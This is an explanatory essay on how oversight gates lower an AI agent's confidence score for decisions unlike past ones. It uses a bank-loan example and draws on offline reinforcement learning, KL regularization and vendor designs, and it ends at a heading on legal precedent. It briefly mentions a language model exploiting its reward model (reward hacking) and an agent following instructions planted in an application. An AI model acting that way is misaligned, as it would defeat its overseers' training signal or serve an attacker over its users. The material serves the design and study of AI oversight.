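# Penalizing Novelty in an AI Agent's Confidence and What Correct Unusual Actions Lose

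## What a novelty penalty is and how it enters an agent's confidence

A novelty penalty is the amount by which an oversight system lowers its confidence in an AI agent's decision because the decision does not resemble earlier ones. An agent is an AI system that takes or recommends actions, such as paying an invoice or renewing a prescription. Companies that run many agents cannot have a person check every action, so they add a checkpoint before decisions take effect, and some checkpoints compare each decision with past ones. They penalize novelty because a language model can be confident and wrong, which seems most likely in cases unlike any it has handled. But a decision can also differ from earlier ones because it improves on them, or because nobody has seen such a case before.

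Suppose a bank uses an agent to decide on small-business loans. An oyster farmer applies for $40,000. She earns nearly all her income in three winter months, which looks alarming on a form designed for monthly revenue, but ten years of accounts show that she has always had enough cash to get through the summer. The agent approves the loan. Before the money moves, a second program compares the approval with the bank's record of past decisions, which includes cafés, shops and plumbers but no oyster farms. The program computes a resemblance score, which measures how close the new decision is to those in the record. A low resemblance score reduces the confidence score, which determines whether the decision goes ahead, goes to review or stops. This reduction is the novelty penalty. Here it brings the confidence score below the bank's threshold for going ahead automatically, so a loan officer or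 another system reviews the approval before it takes effect. If the farmer is a good risk, the penalty has delayed a correct departure, which is a decision that differs from past practice and is right.

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) explain that an agent without a gate either acts on every answer, including the wrong ones, or sends every answer to a reviewer and moves no faster than the reviewers do. With a confidence score and a threshold, the agent can act on answers that score high enough and send the rest to a reviewer. If people read the score as a probability, it also needs to be calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the agent is right. For example, about 60% of the decisions scored 0.6 should turn out correct.

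Calibration isn't enough, though. If an agent is right 80% of the time, a program that prints 0.80 beside every decision is perfectly calibrated but can't separate right decisions from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch came close to this case with a small language model that answered mostly reading-comprehension questions. The model's ratings of its own answers had one of the lowest calibration errors in the comparison (0.07) but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A small classifier that read the model's internal state had three times the calibration error (0.22), yet at a cut-off of 0.5 it accepted 76% of the correct answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were correct. Relabelling the scale afterwards can fix poor calibration but not a poor ranking. A novelty penalty changes the ranking by moving unfamiliar decisions below familiar ones. Whether that helps depends on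 whether the agent's unfamiliar decisions go wrong more often.

### A weighted score, worked through

Adjudon, a company that sells oversight software for agents, publishes a design simple enough to work through by hand. The design illustrates the mechanism, but the published description includes no test of whether the score identifies bad decisions, so it is not evidence that the mechanism works.

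Adjudon's *Confidence Engine* describes a score made up of three signals. The first is the probability the model gives to its chosen output, taken from its token probabilities or from a figure the model reports. The second is how clearly that output beats the alternatives. For example, "approve" at 0.52 against "block" at 0.48 is only a slight preference. Adjudon calls this signal entropy and describes a clear preference as high entropy, which reverses the usual meaning, so "clarity of preference" is a safer term. The third signal is resemblance to the past.

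To compute resemblance, the software sends the agent's input and output together to an embedding model, which turns text into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the new vector with the stored vectors of the same agent's past decisions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

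Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. On Adjudon's scale, a score near 1 means the agent has made very similar decisions many times, and a score near 0 means the decision has no precedent. Once a decision is approved, its vector is added to the record, and the effects of this rule build up over time.

Adjudon does not specify whether the score measures similarity to the closest stored decision or an average over many. Suppose the bank had made 1,000 loans, 40 of them to fish farms. The oyster loan would look familiar if the score used only the closest loan, but strange if it averaged over the whole record. With averaging, every later fish-farm loan would look strange too, however well the first 40 had gone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a manual for people who build agents, advises lowering confidence when the current situation is far,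 by embedding distance, from the nearest memory the agent can retrieve.

The three signals then go into a weighted sum:

confidence score = 0.40 × model probability + 0.30 × clarity of preference + 0.30 × resemblance

Suppose the model probability is 0.90 and the clarity is 0.80. Together they contribute 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60 to the agent's confidence, regardless of how closely the loan resembles past cases. For an ordinary café loan, a resemblance of 0.95 adds 0.285, for a total of 0.885. For the oyster farm loan, a resemblance of 0.20 adds 0.06, for a total of 0.66. The novelty penalty is the confidence lost relative to a perfect match, 0.30 × (1 − resemblance), or 0.015 for the café and 0.24 for the oyster farm.

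With a threshold of 0.75, the café loan passes easily, but the oyster loan would need a resemblance of 0.50. Higher scores on the other two signals would lower that requirement, but only to about 0.17. Even if both were a perfect 1.00, the sum would be 0.70, and making up the missing 0.05 would take a resemblance of at least 0.05 / 0.30. No decision below that minimum can pass. The minimum depends on the threshold. A sample rule in Adjudon's *Policy Engine* blocks payment decisions that score under 0.70, so two perfect signals are exactly enough even with a resemblance of zero. If either signal is less than perfect, some resemblance is again required.

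| Decision | Model probability | Clarity | Resemblance | Score | At a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary café loan | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.885 | goes ahead |
| Oyster loan | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.66 | review |
| Café loan, model torn | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.66 | review |
| Perfect signals, almost no precedent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.73 | review |
| Weak signals, exact repeat of the past | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | goes ahead |

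The last row shows the other effect of a weighted sum, which is that a strong signal can offset a weak one. A familiar decision can pass with fairly weak reasoning, while an unfamiliar one may fail even when its reasoning is nearly as strong as possible.

The resemblance signal has some merit because it is the only part of the score that comes from outside the model. When a model chooses between two options, the probability of the chosen one determines how clear the preference is, so these two signals are not independent, although Adjudon presents all three as if they were. Up to 70% of the score can therefore come from the model's self-assessment. The weighted sum is also not a probability, so a score of 0.66 doesn't mean that 66% of such decisions are right. Adjudon fairly criticizes self-reported confidence for lacking external calibration, but its own score, with weights chosen in advance,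 also lacks it until someone checks the scores against outcomes.

The score's components vary even within the company's own material. Adjudon's technical documentation, *Traces & Confidence Scoring*, combines the historical signal with two different checks, one on whether the output is coherent and relevant and one against written rules. Both versions include the comparison with the past, and both lower confidence for an unusual deviation.

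### Unfamiliar situations and unfamiliar actions

Adjudon describes a low resemblance score as a sign of a novel input, but the vector also includes the output, so either an unfamiliar situation or an unfamiliar action can lower the score. The oyster farmer's case is an unfamiliar situation, because the agent took the ordinary action of approving a loan on standard terms for a kind of applicant it had not met. Suppose instead that a café owner's application matches hundreds in the record, and the agent offers her a loan with no repayments for eighteen months. This is an unfamiliar action in a familiar situation. With the oyster farm, the worry is that the agent may be unable to interpret the application correctly. With the café, the agent has plenty of precedent but has still done something that nobody did before on the same facts. It may have detected something relevant, made a mistake,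 or followed an instruction that someone planted in the application.

A simplified model shows how one vector mixes the two. Suppose the vector consists of a situation part and an action part laid end to end, and let w be the situation's share of the squared length. Then the cosine similarity to a stored decision is

resemblance = w × situation similarity + (1 − w) × action similarity

If the oyster loan has a situation similarity of 0.2 and an action similarity of 1.0, and the odd café loan has the reverse, both score 0.60 with w at 0.5. Real embedding models combine their input in more complicated ways, but you still can't recover both similarities from a single number. The balance between the two parts may matter even more. A loan file runs to many pages and the decision to a line, so the situation could easily outweigh the action. With w at 0.95, the oyster loan scores 0.24 and the odd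 café loan 0.96, slightly above the ordinary café loan in the worked example, so the gate would stop unusual applicants but let unusual decisions through.

The two are not hard to tell apart in principle. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to train agents from an expert's recorded behaviour. The procedure first looks for expert cases that began in a similar state, then uses what the expert did there as guidance. If no recorded state is close enough, it skips the guidance for that step. A similar rule at the bank would compare the café loan with hundreds of near-identical applications and show that it was the odd one out. For the oyster loan it would return "no comparison available", which is more accurate than a low mark.

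Adding resemblance to other signals also blurs the difference between a case the system has rarely seen and a close call. The table has one of each at 0.66. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians with prescribing authority about two cases that an AI prescribing agent had escalated for review. In one, the evidence supported several treatments, and in the other, the system had seen too few similar patients. Of the clinicians, 59.8% said the two need fundamentally different approaches to review, and 22.7% would have handled them alike. For the close call, 71.0% wanted to see the competing options, compared with 36.9% for the rarely seen patient. The share who wanted no recommendation from the AI was 15.3% for the close call and 46.9% for the rarely seen patient. Most respondents came from one university hospital system, so the exact percentages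 may not hold elsewhere. Still, a loan officer who sees only "0.66" lacks information that most of these clinicians would have used. Adjudon's software returns the three parts along with the total, so a bank could show them on the reviewer's screen.

### Other ways to use the past

A designer can use an agent's past decisions without deducting confidence for novelty. In *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, its guidance for companies that build agents on its cloud service, AWS recommends showing past decisions to a human reviewer. When a new decision comes up for review, the system retrieves past ones of the same operation type, by the same agent and with similar parameters, and shows them next to the request. Without them, AWS warns, the reviewer has no baseline of "what normally happens here" and every recommendation looks equally plausible. AWS also recommends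 a flag when a decision's confidence score departs significantly from the historical average for that type of operation. Because the flag compares only scores, it would not catch the oyster farm if the agent were as confident about it as it usually is about cafés.

AWS distinguishes two jobs for a reviewer. In its "evaluator pattern", the reviewer judges whether the agent's recommendation is correct, so the agent's own confidence is useful evidence. In its "gate pattern", the reviewer permits or refuses a risky action the agent is about to take. The agent's confidence is less useful there, because the agent would not have proposed the action if it had judged it wrong. Checks independent of the agent are better evidence, including whether the action deviates from the agent's baseline behaviour. For the bank, whether a loan is sound is a question for the evaluator pattern, and whether the agent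 may send $40,000 to an account it has never paid before is a question for the gate pattern. Unfamiliarity bears much more directly on the payment, where it may point to fraud or manipulation whatever the merits of the loan, but a composite score uses one number for both questions.

Other designs base confidence on how similar cases turned out. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores a model's past attempts with their grades. For a new task, it retrieves the 50 nearest attempts, matched on the task and the model's stated confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded. If 42 of the 50 did, the estimate is 0.84. The method then averages this estimate with a new confidence that the model states after reading the retrieved cases. When the store holds nothing close, the 50 attempts are only loosely related to the task, and their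 success rate moves toward the model's usual rate at that level of stated confidence. The oyster loan would then get roughly the average score for decisions with the same stated confidence, whereas under Adjudon's formula it loses 0.24.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on three sets of agent tasks with four models, and found that it ranked successes above failures at least as well as its rivals in all twelve combinations. On reasoning tasks, at least, the method depended on retrieving similar past attempts, since retrieving them at random ranked answers no better than chance. But the method needs grades from a source independent of the model. When the model graded its own past attempts, the store of attempts became less useful than one with no outcomes in it. This requirement would be hard for a bank to meet, because it may wait years to learn whether a loan was good.

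Layerup's *Confidence Engine*, a commercial system for insurance underwriting, goes by written rules instead. A case starts at 100 points and loses some for each problem, including any material fact that no rule in the insurer's operating procedure covers. Even a familiar kind of case therefore loses points if its material facts aren't covered, while an unprecedented case that the rules cover loses nothing for being new. In Layerup's example settings, a case at 90 or above needs no mandatory review and one below 75 must go to a senior underwriter. Layerup's governing principle is that a score set too high is more dangerous than one set too low, since a low score only triggers a human review. How far that holds depends on how much staff time the review takes and how long it delays correct decisions.

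The fullest academic treatment comes from robotics. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction*, 2024) makes past experience one of five factors in "machine self-confidence." The other four factors in its framework, FaMSeC (Factorized Machine Self-Confidence), are how well the system has understood the user's intent, how well its model fits the world, whether its planning method is good enough for the task, and whether the likely outcomes are acceptable. The paper's running example is a delivery vehicle that must cross a road network before a pursuer catches it. On the vehicle's first attempt, the experience factor is low even when its instructions match the supervisor's wishes exactly, because there is no evidence yet of what it can do. The factor is also low when the vehicle has done badly on the same roads before,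 so a low reading can reflect either evidence against the vehicle or only a lack of evidence.

FaMSeC includes experience as a factor, but Israelsen and colleagues work out only two factors in detail, outcome assessment and solver quality, and describe experience as one of the harder ones to make concrete. They cite an experiment in which 255 people supervised simulated deliveries and did better when they saw self-confidence reports. Those reports covered the same two factors, so the experiment is not evidence that reporting inexperience helps.

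Their discussion of how to combine the factors is more useful here. The options include listing them side by side and reporting only the worst. For the oyster loan, a side-by-side list shows the loan officer 0.90, 0.80 and 0.20, which makes it clear at once what is odd about the case. Reporting only the worst gives 0.20, so novelty alone determines the result. Adjudon's sum gives 0.66. Depending on the method, the same facts can lead to anything from no deduction for novelty to an outright veto.

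### Where a penalty can act

The AWS guidance shows the reviewer the comparison and leaves the conclusion to them. Routing is more forceful. Adjudon's *Policy Engine* returns one of three responses to the company's software: approve the decision, flag it for review, or block it. According to Adjudon's *Policies & Human Review*, reviewers can approve or reject a flagged decision, pass it to someone senior, or settle many at once. When two rules disagree, the more restrictive one applies, so a low-confidence flag would still override a bank's rule to let seasonal farms through.

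The penalty's effect also depends on whether the agent waits for the review. On the *Policy Engine* page, Adjudon tells customers to hold a flagged decision until a person has resolved it, or to proceed with a fallback. In its technical documentation, Adjudon has the agent carry on while the review is pending. If the agent carries on, the oyster farmer has her money before the loan officer opens the file, so the penalty does her little harm but also gives the bank very little protection.

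A penalty can also act during training, before there is any decision to score. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a language model at each step according to how similar its action is to an expert's. *DARIL* (2025), a study of surgical planning, tests rewards based on the cosine similarity between predicted and actual action sequences. Such training should make an agent propose fewer unusual actions. Correct unusual actions lost this way are the hardest to notice, because reviewers would see no low score to overrule.

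The most precise defence of the penalty comes from offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn good actions from a fixed set of past data. The defence is that nobody can reliably estimate the value of an action that rarely appears in the data. There are three objections to the penalty. If it is tied to an institution's own past, it can entrench that institution's errors, because a decision that repeats an old mistake resembles the record more than one that corrects it. It can also suppress sound new judgments, so the oyster farmer waits for her loan, or never gets it, because the record contains no earlier oyster farmer. Finally, it can hide value drift, a gradual change in what an agent's decisions aim at or give weight to, if each decision is similar enough to recent ones to keep the resemblance score high.

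## Why offline reinforcement learning distrusts actions missing from its data

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions by giving it a numerical reward for their results. The program usually learns by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards it gets. In offline reinforcement learning, it can't try actions and learns only from records of past decisions, each giving the situation, the action taken and the reward that followed. This approach suits fields such as medicine and driving, where letting a program experiment would be expensive or dangerous.

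The bank that received the oyster farmer's application is in a similar position. It has a record of past loans, but it can't lend to a thousand oyster farmers just to see which repay. Programs in this position tend to overrate out-of-distribution actions, those that are rare or absent in the data for the situation at hand. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means valuing an action at the low end of the range consistent with the data, so that little-tried actions rank lower.

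### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose the bank has two ways to lend to seasonal businesses and grades every finished loan from 0 to 1. Action A, with equal monthly repayments, has averaged 0.60 over 400 loans. Action B, with repayments timed to the harvest, has averaged 0.80 over 4 loans. A program that picks the highest average will pick B. B may well be better, but four loans can easily go well by luck, which has very little effect on an average over 400 loans.

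Random error is more misleading when there are many actions to choose from. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) considers a set of actions that are all worth 0, where each recorded reward is the true value plus random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average for an action with n trials has a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 100 such actions and one trial each, the highest average will be about 2.5. With 100 trials each, it falls to about 0.25. If some actions have many trials and others few, the highest average tends to belong to an action with few, because averages over fewer trials vary more. The top action's estimate is therefore too high on average, even if each action's estimate is right on average. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation between the program's choice and the error in its estimates.

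The problem gets worse when decisions follow one another. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. To update an estimate, it adds the recorded reward to the highest estimate for any action in the next situation. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that the action with the highest estimate may be one that nobody took. If that estimate is too high, the error passes back to the previous step and then to earlier ones. A program that could act would choose the overrated action, get a poor reward and lower its estimate, but an offline program can't try the action to correct the error.

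Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far favouring actions with high estimated values pulls a policy (a rule for choosing actions) away from its data. They trained three policies from the same starting point. One only imitated the data, while the other two also learned to favour actions with high estimates. The researchers then marked out a region containing roughly 95% of the actions an imitator would take. The imitating policy chose actions outside it 6.8% of the time, compared with 16.8% and 31.3% for the other two. Actions outside the region also tended to have higher estimated values than those inside, which is consistent with overestimation drawing the policies out.

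### Subtracting for uncertainty

The simplest pessimistic rule values each action at its lower confidence bound, the bottom of the range in which its true value plausibly lies. One version subtracts 1/√n from the average:

lower bound = mean − 1/√n

| Action | Mean grade | Trials | Deduction | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, monthly repayments | 0.60 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| B, harvest repayments | 0.80 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

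The program now picks A. The deduction favours what the bank has done often, as the resemblance term in a weighted score does, but the size of the deduction has a statistical basis. For grades between 0 and 1, the chance that an action's true value lies below the estimate left after the deduction is at most about 14%. A designer who wants to be surer can subtract a larger multiple of 1/√n.

Counting trials works for two kinds of loan. It doesn't work for the movements of a robot arm, which hardly ever repeat exactly. Conservative Q-learning, the method that Kumar and colleagues introduced, therefore builds the pessimism into training. In a common version, the program adjusts its estimates to make this total as small as possible:

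α × [ average of log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions ] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

The squared term is ordinary Q-learning. It keeps estimates close to the evidence by pulling them toward the recorded reward plus the estimated value of what follows. The logarithm is a smooth version of a maximum, so it is large when any action in a situation has a high estimate. Minimizing it lowers the highest estimates, whether or not anyone ever took those actions. The average over recorded actions is subtracted, so minimizing the total raises the estimates for those actions. Together, these two terms lower the estimates of actions with high estimates and few records, but have no net effect on actions that are as common in the data as their estimates would suggest. The number α sets the strength of the whole penalty.

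In the bank example, there is a single situation and no later steps, so the target is just the loan's grade. If α is 0.01, the total is smallest when B's estimate has fallen from 0.80 to about 0.37 and A's has risen from 0.600 to about 0.604. The squared term keeps A's estimate close to its target because 99% of the recorded loans are A, but it constrains B's estimate much less because only 1% are B. The program therefore prefers A, as it did under the lower bound, without counting trials explicitly.

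A's estimate is now slightly above its average, so the method doesn't underestimate every action. Kumar and colleagues prove the weaker result that, if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy as a whole is, with high probability, no higher than its true value in any situation in the data. The required α gets smaller with more data. In their experiments, the method often earned two to five times the reward of earlier offline methods.

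The penalty in conservative Q-learning compares actions only within situations that appear in the data. It would mark down the café loan with no repayments for eighteen months, but gives no reason to do the same to the oyster farmer's loan. In an unfamiliar situation every action is more or less untried, and subtracting the same amount from each doesn't change their ranking. Refusing is a partial exception, since the bank knows it can't lose the principal that way. With a gate, by contrast, an applicant's unfamiliarity can push the score below the threshold even if approval is still the best choice.

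### What it costs to find out

If the bank keeps trying B and its average stays at 0.80, B's lower bound will pass A's at 17 trials, which would take thirteen more harvest loans. If B is really worth only 0.40, each of those loans costs the bank 0.20 compared with A, or 2.6 in all, about the value of four type A loans. But if B is worth 0.80 and the bank never tries it again, the bank loses 0.20 on every later decision, or 200 over 1,000 loans. On these figures, the thirteen trials are worth making even if B has only a 2% chance of being worth 0.80 rather than 0.40.

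The number of trials B needs depends on the strength of the penalty. If the bank subtracts 2/√n, A's bound is 0.50 and B needs 45 trials to pass it. But if the bank lends only by the rule, B gets no more trials, so its bound stays at 0.30 however good B is.

The arithmetic makes experimenting look better than it is, because it treats all losses as small and repeatable, while a single bad payment or prescription could do more harm than any number of good ones would make up for. It also assumes that grades arrive soon after the decision, which isn't true for loans. But a permanent penalty on B is hard to defend where mistakes do little harm and results come quickly.

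### What pessimism guarantees

The main guarantee has a short proof, which Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out. Suppose each action's true value lies within some margin b of its average, where b is wide for little-tried actions and narrow for well-tried ones. The pessimistic program picks the action with the highest average minus b. That action is worth at least its own lower bound, and its lower bound is at least as high as the best action's, or the program would have picked the best action instead. The best action's lower bound, in turn, is at most 2b below its true value. So:

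loss ≤ 2 × b for the best action

The margins of the other actions no longer matter. A hundred poorly tested bad actions can't mislead the program, although a rule that picked the highest average might have chosen any of them by luck.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the data on the best action. If B is best, its margin of 0.50 only limits the loss to 1.0, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. More generally, the program's loss is at most any given action's shortfall from the best plus twice that action's margin. If A is truly worth 0.60 and B 0.80, A's shortfall is 0.20 and its margin is 0.05, so the program loses at most 0.30. The program will do nearly as well as the best action it has good data on, but it may miss any better ones.

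Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for decisions that take many steps. The loss depends on how well the data cover the situations the best policy would reach and the actions it would take, and poor coverage elsewhere does no harm. A program trained on data from mediocre decision-makers can outperform them if good actions appear often enough among the bad ones. They also prove that for one broad class of problems, no method can do much better than the pessimistic one in the worst case, because some of the loss comes from information missing from the data.

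The proof assumes that past and future decisions come from the same environment. If a bank's records come from a period of low interest rates, that assumption fails when rates rise, and the guarantee lapses for familiar loans as well as new ones.

### Whether pessimism is the best rule

Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is the same quantity that online methods add as a bonus for little-tried actions, with its sign reversed. A program that can experiment has a reason to prefer B, because trying it will show what B is worth. A program that will never learn anything more has no such reason. It's less obvious that it should actively avoid B, and Xiao and colleagues tested that step by putting optimism and pessimism into one formula:

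score = mean + a/√n

The rule is pessimistic when a is negative, goes by the average when a is zero, and is optimistic when a is positive. For the two loans, it picks A when a = −1 and B when a = 0 or a = 1. Xiao and colleagues prove that all three kinds of rule are close to the best possible in the worst case, as long as a isn't too large in either direction. They also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule that does well on one problem, there is another problem where it does arbitrarily worse than a rule suited to the second problem.

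Suppose past decision-makers tried some actions many times and ignored the rest. If the well-tried actions include a good one and no bad ones, the pessimistic rule selects a good action, while the optimistic rule selects an untried bad one. The optimistic rule does better if the well-tried actions are all bad, because it selects an untried good action while the pessimistic rule selects a bad one. No one can tell from the data alone which case holds, because they contain no information about the untried actions.

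There is still a case for pessimism here, because optimism does better only if past decision-makers tested all the bad actions and neglected all the good ones. Xiao and colleagues calculate how often that happens if the actions with plenty of data are chosen at random. With k actions, the pessimistic rule has the better loss bound with probability at least 1 − 1/k, or at least 90% with ten actions. In their simulations, each rule was best on half the problems with two actions, but as the number of actions grew, the pessimistic rule was best on nearly all of them.

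That last result matters for a gate because many of its decisions are between two options, approve or decline, and the counting argument gives pessimism no advantage when there are only two. A stronger argument is that a competent institution's record reflects learning, since loan officers tend to repeat what has worked, and the pessimistic rule requires only that one of the well-tried actions be good. The case for pessimism therefore depends on how good past practice was, which anyone proposing a departure from it is likely to dispute.

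Xiao and colleagues do find one standard by which pessimism is nearly optimal and the other two rules are not. It measures a rule's loss relative to how hard it is to predict the best action's value, even for someone who knows which action that is. The value of an action with four trials is hard to predict, so a large loss from missing it counts for less, even though this is exactly where a correct departure would matter.

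### Evidence of too much pessimism

One natural way to set the penalty's strength, α, is to choose the value that keeps the program's actions closest to its data. Lin and colleagues tested whether this value also performs best by training conservative Q-learning on a simulated task of moving two cubes. Actions stayed closest to the data at α = 2, but success peaked at α = 10. Above 10, success fell and the actions came no closer to the data. The researchers' explanation is that a very strong penalty flattens all the estimates, so the program can no longer tell good actions from bad ones even where it has data.

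This task shows that closeness to past actions is a poor guide for setting the penalty, though a single task doesn't show that pessimism is generally too strong. If a bank tuned its novelty penalty until the agent's loans looked like the old ones, it would still need to check how the loans turned out to know whether the penalty was too strong or too weak.

Lin and colleagues get better results by training one model to imitate the data and propose several actions, and separately training a value estimate to select the best of them. Over 30 tasks, with one standard way of learning values, average success rose from 47.89% to 68.49%. Even plain Q-learning, without pessimism, worked well for estimating value, because it only had to rank actions that were already close to the data. The method cannot choose an action that the imitation model would never propose, so the result supports staying near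 past behaviour. The gain comes from choosing among the proposed actions by value alone, whereas a weighted score also keeps rewarding similarity to the data.

A different measure of distance from the past is common in training language models. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over actions departs from another:

KL(new, old) = Σₐ new(a) × log( new(a) / old(a) )

KL divergence is zero when the new and old policies are identical and grows as the new policy puts more probability on actions that the old one rarely took. If loan officers offered a repayment holiday in 2% of cases, an agent that offers one in 4% has a KL divergence of about 0.008 from them, and an agent that offers one in half of all cases has about 1.27. If the officers never offered one, any nonzero chance that the agent will makes the divergence infinite. KL regularization subtracts a multiple of this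 number from the reward during training, regardless of whether the holidays were a good idea.

To train a language model from human preferences, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two replies people prefer, then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model scores some strange replies too highly, and a language model trained to maximize that score learns to write them, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers use KL regularization to keep the language model near its starting point, so that it produces replies the reward model can score fairly accurately.

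*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward model itself to be pessimistic. A language model writes a batch of replies to a prompt, up to 128 in the tests, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Training then lowers that reply's score relative to a reference reply, while requiring the reward model to keep predicting the recorded human preferences. A high score that those preferences don't support can be lowered with little effect on the predictions, but a supported score is harder to lower because doing so would make the predictions worse.

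They then trained language models to summarize posts, with and without KL regularization, and had another language model compare the summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL regularization | Wins against human summaries | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

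Removing the KL penalty made results far worse with the ordinary reward model but improved them with the pessimistic one. The improved policy was about ten times as far from the starting point as the one that KL regularization allowed. The penalty had been excluding good policies along with bad ones. The two best results are almost equal, so this isn't evidence that moving away from the starting point produces better summaries, and the models were small, at about a billion parameters. But the result distinguishes distance from past behaviour from high estimates with little evidence behind them, which a novelty penalty treats as the same problem. Once the reward model dealt with unsupported estimates, distance alone was no longer a reason to reject a policy.

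### Penalizing only the harmful departures

If some unfamiliar actions are good, a better penalty would apply only to the bad ones. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose DOSER, a method that attempts this. DOSER first identifies unfamiliar actions, using a generative model trained on the actions in the data. It adds random noise to a new action and has the model restore the original. The model restores familiar actions well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error marks an action as out-of-distribution.

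DOSER then uses another model, trained on the same data, to predict the situation the unfamiliar action would lead to. It classes the action as beneficial if that situation is familiar and its estimated value is at least as high as the value of the situation that would follow the best familiar action. Otherwise, it classes the action as detrimental, and training lowers the action's value toward the minimum possible. A beneficial action gets a bonus based on the predicted improvement.

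For the café with the eighteen-month repayment holiday, DOSER would predict the state of the business afterwards. The loan would pass, despite its unusual terms, if the predicted state was that of a solvent café like many others in the record, and healthier than standard terms would produce. A predicted state unlike any the bank had seen would make the loan fail, however promising it looked.

On nine simulated walking and running tasks from D4RL, a standard benchmark, DOSER averaged 93.2 and conservative Q-learning averaged 77.6, where 100 roughly matches an expert. Treating unfamiliar actions selectively accounts for only about 1.6 points of that lead. Wang and colleagues also ran DOSER with the same detector but a uniform penalty on every unfamiliar action, and that version averaged 91.6. Sparing the beneficial actions raised the average to 92.1, and adding the bonus raised it to 93.2.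 On three of the nine tasks, sparing the beneficial actions without the bonus did worse than penalizing every unfamiliar action.

Another method, A2PR, which sorts good actions from bad only among familiar ones, averaged 93.0, so a program could do about as well on these tasks without taking actions missing from its data. Selectivity helped most on recordings of mixed quality, where the score rose from 58.8 with the uniform penalty to 63.0 with the full method. This fits the theory, in which pessimism does the most harm when past behaviour was poor. Wang and colleagues also found that the penalty needed to be stronger for narrow data and weaker for varied data.

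DOSER depends on its model of consequences, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The model learned from the same recorded actions, so its prediction for an unfamiliar action is an extrapolation, just as the unreliable value estimate was. There is some reason to trust the prediction more, because a simulated leg's position a moment from now follows from physics and is easier to predict than the total reward over a whole run. Lending has no comparable short-term prediction. Predicting how eighteen months without repayments will affect a café is most of the work of judging the loan, and a bank that could do it reliably would have little need for a novelty penalty.

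An earlier selective method also depends on a learned model to predict the next situation. Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025) propose it in *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, objecting that existing methods discourage all unfamiliar actions alike. Their method compares the value of the predicted situation with the values that would follow 25 actions typical of past behaviour, and favours the new action if it beats a chosen percentile of them. By choosing the percentile, designers set how much better than ordinary practice an unfamiliar action must look.

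### Policies that go on learning

All these methods assume that the policy will be deployed as it is. In their September 2026 position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues argue that this assumption makes conservatism appropriate, but that it holds less and less often. Many systems now keep improving after deployment by using what has happened so far in a task, planning ahead, or training further. Pessimism can make these systems miss good actions, because they will hardly ever try an action whose probability offline training has reduced to almost nothing. Further training doesn't reliably fix this, because it often strengthens behaviour that the policy already has and seldom discovers anything new.

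Ni and colleagues stress that an action's absence from the data shows uncertainty about the action and is no evidence that it is bad. They want offline training to leave some probability on such actions and to produce policies that keep track of results and correct themselves. They consider this compatible with caution, since a policy can avoid large risks and still revise its decisions as evidence comes in. This is a proposal about what to aim for, and its strength depends on whether the system can get useful feedback soon enough and without unacceptable losses.

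How this argument applies to a gate depends on what happens after the gate flags an unusual decision. If a loan officer reviews and approves the oyster farmer's loan and the bank later records the result, the bank has a little evidence when the next oyster farm applies, and a penalty that shrinks with evidence can start to fall. If the gate blocks the loan, the bank learns nothing from the case, and the next oyster farmer faces the same penalty.

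### Rewards that a resemblance score may not have

In offline reinforcement learning, the penalty on unfamiliar actions is justified as a correction to their estimated value, which can be calculated because the data include rewards. A resemblance score may have no rewards to use. In Adjudon's design, for example, decisions enter the record when they are approved, before anyone can know how they will turn out.

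Suppose the bank has also made 400 loans of a third kind, with a large final payment (action C), and they have averaged only 0.20. C's lower bound is 0.15 and B's is 0.30, so a pessimistic program prefers B, even though B has been tried only four times. A program that judges actions only by their resemblance to the data uses just the number of trials, or something like it, and ranks C far above B. Both programs are cautious about B, but only the pessimistic one can discover that C is worse.

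## How courts follow, distinguish and overrule past decisions

Courts also judge new cases by past ones, usually without measuring how the past decisions turned out. In common-law countries such as England, Australia and the United States, judges have developed rules for when they must follow an earlier decision, when they may decline to, and who can declare it wrong. A precedent is a past decision that later decision-makers must either follow or give reasons for not following. Lawyers call the practice of following precedents *stare decisis*, Latin for "to stand by things decided".

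### What it means for a precedent to bind

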